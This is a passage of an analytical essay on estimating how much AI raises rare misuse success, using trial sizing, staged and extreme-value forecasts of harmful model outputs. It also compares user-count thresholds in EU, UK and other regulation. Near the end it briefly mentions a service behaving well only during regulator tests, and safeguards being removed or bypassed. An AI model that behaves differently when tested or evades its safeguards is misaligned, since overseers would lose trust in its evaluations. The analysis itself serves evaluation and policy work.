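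In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) instead propose the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. In the example, the ratio is 1.05 for mean scores and 5 for full success, so a report that gave only the first would mislead readers. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. A small trial could easily produce an infinite ratio when the true ratio is finite. With 77 people in each group, about the size of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, there is a 30% chance that somebody succeeds with AI and nobody succeeds without it. There is also a 63% chance that nobody in either group succeeds, which would leave the ratio undefined.

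### The size of a direct test

The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, gives the number of people needed in each arm of a trial:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% power). With success rates of 0.1% without AI and 0.5% with it, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.00597 / 0.000016, or about 2,900 people per arm. The researchers would still expect only about three successes in the arm without AI and 15 in the arm with it.

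Stricter standards require more people. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm, so they want at least 95% power, which would take about 4,850 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives priority to avoiding false alarms and sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would take about 5,000 people per arm at 80% power. When deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon, avoiding a miss seems more important, since developers can investigate a false alarm before release but may not be able to undo a release.

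Few researchers could afford a study large enough to measure rare successes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, says that well-powered uplift studies need large samples and can be expensive to run. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a pilot that seeking statistical power makes no sense for such studies. It recommends recording success at key points in a procedure and describing how people actually used the AI. Those records would help explain a result, but records from a dozen volunteers can't distinguish a success rate of one in 1,000 from one in 200.

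Large samples are easier to get when an AI agent can do the whole task. The agent that RAND researchers tested on simulated hacking exercises solved them all for less than $20, so cost would be the main obstacle to running it 2,900 times on a harder exercise. For tasks that still need a person, researchers have to get more information from fewer participants, and every method for doing that relies on assumptions the trial may not test.

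### Recruiting people more likely to succeed

A trial can use fewer participants if it recruits only people who might succeed. Suppose only 5% of would-be offenders have the skill to complete the task, and AI raises the success rate of this skilled group from 2% to 10%. Averaged over all would-be offenders, the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A trial restricted to skilled people would need only about 135 per arm, because success is more common among them.

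Researchers would then reweight the result to the real population. If group g makes up a fraction w of would-be offenders,

tail uplift = sum over groups of w × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)

which here is 0.05 × 8 points, or 0.4 points. The calculation assumes that the other 95% gain nothing. If AI raised their success rate from zero to just 0.4%, total tail uplift would nearly double, and a trial that had excluded them would never show it. A safer design would include some unskilled people and recruit extra skilled ones.

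The weight is harder to defend than the success rates. Tail uplift is 0.08 points if skilled people are 1% of would-be offenders, and 1.6 points if they are 20%. Nobody has a list of would-be offenders to calculate that percentage from. It can't be taken from census data on education either, because people who want to commit fraud or build a weapon may be more or less skilled than the public.

Persistence matters as well as skill. Researchers could set a tedious preliminary task and invite back only those who finish it. They would have to do this before assigning anyone to use AI, because AI may affect who gives up. The recruits could still differ from offenders in other ways. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that employees of AI companies, who are convenient to recruit, may be more technically sophisticated than many of the people the study is about.

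Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving medium- and high-skilled people out of their study of weapons planning. They argue that such people can already plan attacks, so including them would confuse existing ability with help from AI. They also say that company safety policies mostly concern whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. The first reason is weak, because a comparison group of equally skilled people without AI would remove the effect of existing ability. The second describes the policies fairly.

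Their main test also relies on averages. They count a measure of plan quality as showing material uplift only if the groups differ significantly and the average rises by at least 10% of the measure's range. In the example above, the average rises by 2% of the range, so a fivefold increase in full success would not count. Gupta and colleagues report one result about high performance, the share of AI-assisted plans for which experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better. It ranged from 19% for biological plans to 69% for chemical ones. There was no equivalent figure for people without AI, so this result doesn't show how much the model's instruction added.

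### Splitting the task into stages

Rare success often means passing several stages, each of which is fairly common. For three stages,

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2)

If a task has three stages, each with a 10% success rate, the chance of completing all three is 0.1%. If AI raises each rate to 17.1%, the chance becomes 0.5%. Researchers can measure each stage separately by giving participants a finished version of the earlier stages. By a rough calculation, this would take about 125 attempts per stage in each arm, or 380 across the three stages, compared with 2,900 attempts at the whole task.

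*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) tested this approach on AI agents working alone. The researchers chose ten tasks in which each step depended on the one before, ran the agents 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each stage, and compared the two estimates. When an agent had to give the right answer at every stage in the right order, the staged estimate worked well, and the true success rate fell outside its 97.5% interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the staged method consistently underestimated the success rate, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

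The agents had found other routes, and an agent that skips a planned stage may still finish. Real offenders care only about the result, so the second comparison is the relevant one, and its error understates the danger. The error could also distort an estimate of uplift. If AI shows people routes that the researchers did not plan for, the staged method will miss more successes in the AI group than in the group without AI.

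Differences between people create a further problem. Suppose one person in ten can pass every stage and the rest can pass none. Each stage then has a 10% success rate, and multiplying the rates for three stages gives 0.1%, but a random person's true chance of completing the task is 10%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which a hidden factor decides whether every attempt succeeds. The formula requires the success rate among those who passed the earlier stages, who tend to be the most able. With an AI agent, researchers can measure this by copying a successful run and letting a hundred copies continue from there. Because they can't copy a person, they may have to wait for people to pass the earlier stages unaided, and if 10% of those who attempt each stage pass it, only 1% will reach the third.

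Researchers can also learn little about persistence from staged tests unless they know how much progress an agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analysed a published test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer was up to 185 if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

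An agent that starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row. If each step succeeds with a small probability p, its chance of completing the task within B attempts is about B × p⁴. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes, so its chance is about (B × p)⁴/24, which grows much faster as B increases. Many offenders are probably closer to the second case. For example, a hacker who has stolen a password can usually try the next step again tomorrow. The calculation also assumes that the agent does not improve with practice and that the planned route is the only one, so even the limit of ten attempts may be too high.

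### Fitting a model to the highest results

Another approach uses the best results in a trial to predict results that nobody in it achieved. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, shows that the upper tails of many distributions take one of a few simple shapes. In the simplest, the chance of going further beyond a high score falls exponentially. Suppose 20 of 400 participants score above 72, by an average of seven points. The predicted chance of a score of 100 is

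0.05 × e^(−28/7) ≈ 0.09%

where 28 is the distance from 72 to 100. If the 20 people had beaten 72 by an average of nine points, the prediction would be 0.22%. With so few people, a difference of two points could easily be luck. The method also assumes that the last points are the same kind of challenge as the earlier ones. It fails if full success needs something that none of the 400 could do, such as obtaining a controlled material.

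The method works better for AI models because researchers can repeat a question to a model hundreds of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than its developers tested. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a random answer to it shows a given harmful behaviour. Most queries in their tests had tiny probabilities, and much of the risk came from the few with the largest. To make a forecast, they estimate the probability p for each query in a small test set and convert it to a score of −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Finally, they extend the line to the much larger number of queries expected after release.

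Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Extending the line through these points gives a forecast of about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries, one in 60 for the worst of 100,000, and one in 15 for the worst of a million. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answers, yet after release, repeating the worst query could produce one within a few dozen tries.

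Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Another model wrote 100,000 queries on each subject, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores rather than only the highest, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

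A more realistic test counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. Forecasts in this test were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, although they extended to at most 10,000 queries. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

These results give some support to using deployment size to predict harm. If every harmful query has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a usable answer, 1,000 such queries have about a 1% chance of producing at least one, and a million are almost certain to. A service with more users will receive more queries, and if the mix of queries is the same everywhere, the largest service will also receive the most effective ones. But the risk depends on the number of harmful queries, and one operator's software can add thousands of those in a day. A provider would therefore learn more from counting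 harmful queries than from counting users.

The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their wording after each refusal, as a determined offender would. They did not compare the answers with what a person could find elsewhere, so the method predicts harmful output but does not measure uplift.

Two later papers build on this work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the computation needed to measure small probabilities by steering a model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasts to AI agents. Neither solves the problem for human participants, who can't repeat a task under identical conditions because they learn from each attempt.

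### Actors, attempts, success and damage

Even a perfect estimate of tail uplift would not give the total harm, which also depends on how many people try, how often, and what happens when they succeed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine these factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states:

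expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers, and multiply the steps' conditional success rates, much as in the staged method. For each scenario, they estimate the harm first without AI, then with the best AI systems of 2025, and then with a future system that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts made the AI estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, they used a language model playing five different experts.

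AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors was consistently the main reason, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. A test that measures only the chance of success would therefore miss much of the effect, such as attackers using AI to pursue more valuable targets. In this model, the number of people who use an AI system matters only if it affects one of the four factors, most obviously the number of actors.

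Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their results support this. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimates showed AI reducing harm. This was partly because the simulated experts thought current tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI. Cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its mean, so part of the apparent fall came from leaving out the worst cases. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, which experts find hard to estimate by intuition, and suggest modelling it separately.

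A small calculation with invented numbers shows why it helps to treat types of offender separately.

| Type of offender | Number | Attempts per year, each | Success without AI | Success with AI | Damage per success | Harm added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.5% | $5,000 | $0.4 million |
| Skilled individual | 200 | 20 | 2% | 3% | $50,000 | $2 million |
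| Organised group | 5 | 500 | 10% | 12% | $200,000 | $10 million |

The five groups account for 81% of the harm AI adds, even though AI raises their success rate by only a fifth and multiplies the beginners' by five. Beginners account for about 95% of the average gain in success rates, and a trial that sampled these offenders at random would almost certainly include none of the groups. Total harm with AI is $66.5 million a year. It would fall by 18% if one group stopped, but by less than 1% if half the beginners did.

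Averaging each factor over all 10,205 offenders before multiplying would give a total of about $0.9 million, roughly 76 times too low. This happens because the groups try more often, succeed more often and do more damage each time, and averaging the factors separately leaves out that connection. Murray and colleagues largely avoid the error by giving each scenario one level of attacker skill.

The answer also depends heavily on the groups' gain of two percentage points, which is the most important number in the table. If AI gave the groups no help, the total added harm would be $2.4 million instead of $12.4 million. A trial is unlikely ever to measure this gain, because detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 attempts per arm, more than all five groups make in a year.

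### Unknown intent and untested tasks

Any of these calculations can be badly wrong when extended beyond the data. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often queries would exceed a set level of risk when none in the test set had done so. Using the same test queries, their own method was off by a factor of about six on average, while the simpler curve was off by a factor of about 4,500. They could check both forecasts because they had 100,000 queries on each subject. Someone forecasting for billions of queries, or for a weapon nobody has built, could not check the result this way.

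Trials measure what people can do once they have agreed to try, but reveal little about who would try in real life. Gupta and colleagues gave participants a page about an imaginary attacker's life and motives to help them think like one. Because participants had only six hours on the first day, the researchers told the expert judges not to mark down brief plans that covered the necessary steps. Any scores for different types of offender, such as those in the UK fraud evaluation by Mai and colleagues, would need to be weighted by the number of offenders of each type. AI may also change those numbers by making crime look easier, which no trial with paid volunteers can measure.

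Researchers can't let anyone complete the most dangerous tasks, so they use a safe substitute or ask experts to judge a plan. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating a substitute by checking how well it predicts performance on similar safe tasks. They give explaining a quarter of the variation as an example of an acceptable standard, which would leave three quarters unexplained even before anyone extended the result to a real weapon. A substitute can also be too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which volunteers without AI mostly completed the procedure, so AI could do little to improve the results.

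Expert judgements of plans vary widely. For the AI-assisted biological plans in the study by Gupta and colleagues, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while experts on terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. The study's rule was to use the lower rating, which put the plans below its 4% threshold for concern, a figure based on past attacks. The higher rating would have put them above it. None of the 89 past biological plots in the database behind the threshold caused 100 or more casualties, so 19.6% looks much too high unless these plans were far better than those of real attackers. When experts disagree this much about the average plan, their judgements of whether AI raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% would be little better than guesses.

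## Rules that set duties by number of users

Regulators can count a service's users far more easily than they can measure how much it helps the most dangerous of them. Several governments therefore sort services into risk tiers by number of users, with heavier duties above each threshold. The thresholds range from 10,000 business users in one European Union law to 45 million monthly users in another.

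| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A presumption of high market impact, one of several criteria for "systemic risk" |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| UK Online Safety Act, Category 1 | 34 million monthly UK users and a system that recommends content, or 7 million if users can also reshare posts | The most extra duties, including transparency reports and tools for avoiding some content |
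| UK Online Safety Act, Category 2A | 7 million monthly UK users of a general search engine | Transparency reports, fuller risk assessments and action against fraudulent advertising |
| UK Online Safety Act, Category 2B | 3 million monthly UK users and direct messaging | Mainly transparency reports |
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | A free tool for detecting the provider's AI-generated content |
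| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | An average of 1 million daily users in South Korea, or high revenue | Foreign companies must appoint a local representative |
| Chinese draft rules on human-like AI companions (December 2025) | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | A security assessment |

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models present systemic risk. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII. RTR's *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, lists seven of them, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, business users and registered end users. Only the criterion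 for business users includes a number, 10,000, and a model that reaches it is not designated automatically, because the Commission weighs reach alongside the other criteria.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT in the Act's top tier, making it the first AI chatbot there, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for that tier. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* lists 28 services in the tier.

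The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include reducing the risk that ChatGPT spreads illegal content. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT.

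British rules cover less of ChatGPT. The *Register of categorised services*, published in July 2026 by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, puts ChatGPT's search engine in Category 2A. Ofcom says it has not found that the Category 2A duties extend to the rest of the chatbot. A scammer who asks ChatGPT to polish a love letter would presumably be using the part outside that category.

### Compute and revenue

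A threshold based on training compute can impose duties before a model is released, because the developer already knows how much computing power it used. But compute indicates how capable a model is, not how likely people are to misuse it. RTR puts the training of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained on a similar amount of text, would have needed about a fiftieth as much, or 7.5 × 10^23, which is less than a tenth of the threshold. Yet in tests by Mai and colleagues, an uncensored version of the smaller model gave the most usable answers to disguised fraud requests.

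California's 2025 frontier AI law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford safety staff and outside audits but a poor guide to harm, since a free, downloadable model can do damage without earning its developer anything. Röttger and colleagues prefer counting users to counting revenue or employees because even small companies may serve many people. Ofcom's *Categorisation* (2024), part of its research for the British thresholds, found limited evidence that revenue or staff numbers affect how content spreads.

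### The case for counting users

User thresholds make sense for harms that come from ordinary use, such as political bias, because these harms grow with the number of users. They also make sense for platforms that publish what their users make, as X did with Grok's images, because more users means a larger audience for harmful posts. This second reason is weaker for a chatbot that shows each answer only to the person who asked for it.

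A threshold also gives companies a clear rule, so they can track their own user numbers and prepare for new duties. An assessment of danger, by contrast, may depend on which experts carry it out. But a clear threshold can still be arbitrary. Ofcom found no research showing a number of users above which content spreads markedly faster or more widely. The British thresholds of 34, 7 and 3 million users are simply about 50%, 10% and 5% of the population.

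The thresholds also benefit small organisations. In a parliamentary debate on them, the government's minister said the Online Safety Act may cover up to 100,000 services (Hansard, *Online Safety Act 2023*, 2025). Ofcom's register of services with additional duties has 39 entries. The other services still have basic duties, but a village forum does not have to produce the transparency reports that Ofcom expects from YouTube.

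Large companies are also easier to punish. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, about 2% of the total. Most of the early targets were small services based overseas. Griffiths thinks larger companies are more likely to pay, and Ofcom can pursue any assets they have in Britain. A regulator with limited staff could therefore prevent more harm by concentrating on large services, even if some small ones are more dangerous.

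### A proposal for measuring reach

Annex XIII does not explain how to count a model's users, so Röttger and colleagues designed a method in their 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Every company that offers a model to enough people would report its monthly users, whether or not it developed the model. The company would count registered users, internet addresses for people without accounts, and API customers, leaving out anyone who made only a few requests. A regulator would then add up all the companies' figures for each model.

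The proposal has two thresholds. A company would start reporting at a few thousand users, which Röttger and colleagues expect would cover hundreds of companies. A model's total reach would become relevant to systemic risk at a much higher number, perhaps millions of users. The researchers don't give exact numbers because nobody knows how many people use each model. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds.

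The researchers reject easier measures, such as downloads or mentions on social media, because these show a model's popularity but not how many people use it in a given month. Surveys would not work either, since most people don't know which version of a model they are using. API figures don't include the people who use a customer's app, so the app's operator would have to report those users separately. Some people would be counted twice, but the researchers think the effect would be negligible.

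Counting users is a sensible way to measure the harms of ordinary use, but it was not designed to measure deliberate misuse. The researchers assume that nobody can see what people ask a model, and their count leaves out private use and people who only receive a model's output.

A company whose model entered the tier mainly because of its reach would face duties aimed largely at other dangers. Röttger and colleagues found that a draft of the EU's code of practice for these models focused on dangerous capabilities. Protecting a model's files from theft, for example, does not reduce political bias. They conclude that most of the duties are general enough to cover risks from both capabilities and reach, but warn that including widely used models with weaker capabilities could divert attention from the most dangerous ones.

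The fraudulent dating apps that ran on Claude show how this method could undercount users. Anthropic would presumably have reported the studio behind the apps as one API customer. The apps' 25,000 victims were also interacting directly with Claude, and many probably sent enough messages to count as users. If most of the victims had lived in the EU, the studio would have had to report them. But that would have meant telling a regulator that its supposed singles were software, which a fraudster has good reason to hide. Without the studio's report, the operation would have added only one user to Claude's total.

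An honest report of user numbers would hardly have helped, because another 25,000 users would rarely push a model past a threshold of several million. The total would also have counted the victims as ordinary users. Somebody would have had to look at the apps or the conversations to discover the fraud, and the proposed reports cover neither.

### The British dispute over "small but risky" services

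British politicians have argued about this problem since before the Online Safety Act became law in 2023. Every service the Act covers must deal with illegal content, but only those above its thresholds have extra duties. While Parliament was debating the bill, Carnegie UK's *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill* objected that small sites dedicated to hatred and harassment would not face measures proportionate to the harm they did.

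In July 2023, Baroness Morgan persuaded the House of Lords to change "and" to "or" in the bill. Until then, every Category 1 threshold had to combine a number of users with particular features. The change, which ministers accepted in September, let the government use either one alone. This seemed to allow ministers to put a small suicide forum in the same category as Facebook.

An earlier version of the bill told the government to consider the risk of harm to adults when setting the Category 1 thresholds. The final Act refers instead to "how easily, quickly and widely" users' content spreads, as Kyle (2024), then the technology secretary, explained to Parliament. Content generally spreads more widely on a large service, so the new wording favoured a threshold based on size.

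Ofcom relied on this wording in its advice to the government in February 2024. It rejected using features alone because the same features spread content less quickly and widely on a small service than on a large one. It also rejected using user numbers alone because some popular services mainly carry private messages between a few people. Kyle accepted Ofcom's thresholds that December, saying he wanted to bring the duties into force quickly and avoid unintended consequences.

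Many members of the Lords were furious. During the debate on February 24, 2025, Baroness Morgan pointed out that the Act required the government to take the spread of content into account but did not make it the only consideration. Lord Russell described a member of an extremist group on the messaging service Telegram who had been jailed for offences including encouraging suicide, and argued that such groups can do terrible harm without a wide audience. The minister, Baroness Jones, conceded that the law allowed a threshold without user numbers but said the government had not found a workable one. She feared that such a threshold would bring in hundreds of small, low-risk services.

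That fear was reasonable for some features. Ofcom had examined 101 services that each reached at least 5% of British internet users aged 15 and over, and found that 44 recommended content. A rule based only on recommendation systems would have covered those 44 and an unknown number of smaller services, many of them harmless. But the government could have chosen a rarer feature or looked at services one by one. Lord Parkinson, who had taken the bill through the Lords as a minister, doubted that judging services individually would bring in hundreds of them.

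Baroness Jones had a better argument, which was that many Category 1 duties would have had no effect on a forum that exists to promote suicide. One duty requires services to enforce their own terms, but such a forum will not have terms against promoting suicide. Another requires them to give adults tools to avoid harmful content, which does little for people who have gone there to find it.

The Lords voted by 86 to 55 to regret the thresholds and call for their withdrawal. The vote could not block them, and they came into force three days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act category thresholds with additional obligations were implemented by Ofcom*.

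Ofcom soon tested whether the basic duties were enough in its *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), which it opened in April 2025. The Act applied to the forum, regardless of its number of users, because people in Britain could use it and its content posed a material risk of significant harm to them. In July 2025 the forum blocked British internet addresses, but that November the charity Samaritans found that people could still reach it through a copy at another address. Ofcom later found that registered users could get in without disguising their location, and in May 2026 it fined the provider £950,000.

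Griffiths puts the total of all paid fines at £135,000, so the forum's provider had not paid by October. Bennett (2026) reports in *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock* that Ofcom said in July it could take no further legal action once the forum had blocked most British users, though people could still get around the block. Griffiths explains that Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a service only while that service is breaking the law. He wants Parliament to allow orders against services that have stopped but could easily start again.

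This case partly supports both sides. The critics were right that a small service could be dangerous enough to need a lot of attention. But the Act's basic duties applied to the forum despite its low tier, so the tier did not stop Ofcom from acting. Extra duties would not have removed the main obstacles, which were an overseas provider that did not pay and a court process that the provider could avoid by blocking visitors.

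Ofcom's register has not settled the argument. It includes Uber Eats and the fitness app Strava, both in Category 2B, but not Telegram or 4chan, although Ofcom was still assessing a few services when it published the list. Ofcom explains in its *FAQs* (2026) that the thresholds depend only on user numbers and features, so it cannot add a risky service that has too few users. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) reports that the Act's supporters complain of weak enforcement, while critics say it discourages small, low-risk forums.

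### Other ways to set a tier

Suppose a regulator must choose how to assign duties to two services. One is a chatbot with strong safeguards, 100 million users and 10 abusive operators. The other is a website that uses an uncensored model to edit uploaded photographs so that the people in them appear nude. It has 50,000 users and 100 abusive operators. These are the invented numbers from the earlier example.

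| Basis for the tier | Chatbot | Website | Main cost | A way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million users | In | Out | Misses small services | Divide a service into several smaller ones |
| Capability and safeguards | Probably out | In, if tested | Repeated testing of many services | Behave well only during tests |
| Tested tail uplift | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Trials with thousands of people | Run a trial too small to find anything |
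| Reported incidents | Probably in | Possibly out | People suffer harm before the duties apply | Avoid looking for incidents |
| Editing photographs of real people | In if it offers editing | In | Includes harmless photo editors | Move editing to a separate service |
| Size and a risky feature | In if it offers editing | Out | Misses small services | Stay below the size threshold |
| Size or a risky feature | In | In | Many more services to supervise | Remove or disguise the feature |

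A tier based on capability and safeguards would depend on what users can get from a service. The regulator could send both services the same harmful requests and give extra duties to any service that fulfilled too many. This should separate the chatbot from the website, and it takes fairly little work because another AI model can grade most of the answers. But the regulator would need to find the website first, and repeat the test whenever either service changed its model. A dishonest provider might recognise the test accounts and refuse their requests. Someone could also pass the test with a guarded model, then release a copy whose safeguards others could remove.

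Tail uplift is closer to what regulators want to know, but it depends on the task. The website might be far more helpful than ordinary photo software for making sexual images, yet give no useful help with a biological weapon. The chatbot's underlying model might help a great deal with biology if someone got past its safeguards. A regulator would need a separate trial for each serious harm, and even one trial could require thousands of participants. The website's owner could not afford that, so the public would have to pay or the service would go untested. A company that ran its own trial could recruit too few people to detect an effect, then truthfully report that it found no significant one.

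In principle, incidents are better evidence than a test because they are real harm, but the number recorded depends on who is looking. Suppose each operator in the example causes one serious incident a year. The chatbot's investigators find eight of its 10 incidents, while victims and journalists uncover five of the website's 100. A tier that starts at six recorded incidents would include only the chatbot, so the company that searched hardest would face the heaviest duties. Inspections and reports from victims could reduce this bias, but the tier would still take effect only after someone had been harmed. The website's owner could also close the site and reopen it under another name with no recorded incidents.

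A rule about features can apply before anyone gets hurt. A rule covering every service that can edit photographs of real people would include the website, but also programs that remove red-eye or brighten wedding pictures. A narrower rule, covering only services that can make people appear naked, would affect fewer harmless products. Its wording would matter a lot, because a provider could try to avoid the rule by calling the feature a "swimwear preview" or letting customers add it through another company's software.

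Adding a size requirement to a feature requirement can make a rule worse. If a service must meet both to be in the tier, a small website is left out however dangerous its feature is. If meeting either is enough, the tier can include both the small website and a large service. Baroness Morgan's amendment allowed this second kind of rule in Britain, and it works best when the chosen feature is rare among harmless services.

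A regulator could also multiply a service's number of users by the share of harmful test requests it fulfils. Suppose the chatbot fulfils 1% of them and the website 90%. The chatbot's score is 100 million × 0.01, or 1 million, while the website's is 50,000 × 0.9, or 45,000. The chatbot scores about 22 times as high even though the website has ten times as many abusive operators. The formula fails because the two services attract different kinds of people. To correct it, a regulator would need to know how many users are offenders, but user thresholds were supposed to make that information unnecessary.

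A threshold that depends on what a service does avoids some of this difficulty. Britain's Category 1 threshold already works this way, falling from 34 million users to 7 million when people can reshare posts. A regulator could set the threshold at 45 million users for an ordinary chatbot but 10,000 for a service that undresses people in photographs. The lower threshold would cover the website but not a hobbyist with a few dozen visitors. The owner could split the website into six copies with about 8,300 users each, so the regulator would have to combine the user counts of services run by the same people. That would require the kind of investigation that AI companies use to link accounts to an operator.

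The two services would also need different duties. The chatbot's owner could publish reports, hire investigators and let outsiders test its safeguards. The website's owner might ignore such duties, as some overseas providers have ignored Ofcom's fines. A regulator would probably achieve more by requiring payment companies, advertisers and internet providers to stop dealing with the website. British courts can already order this while a service is breaking the law.
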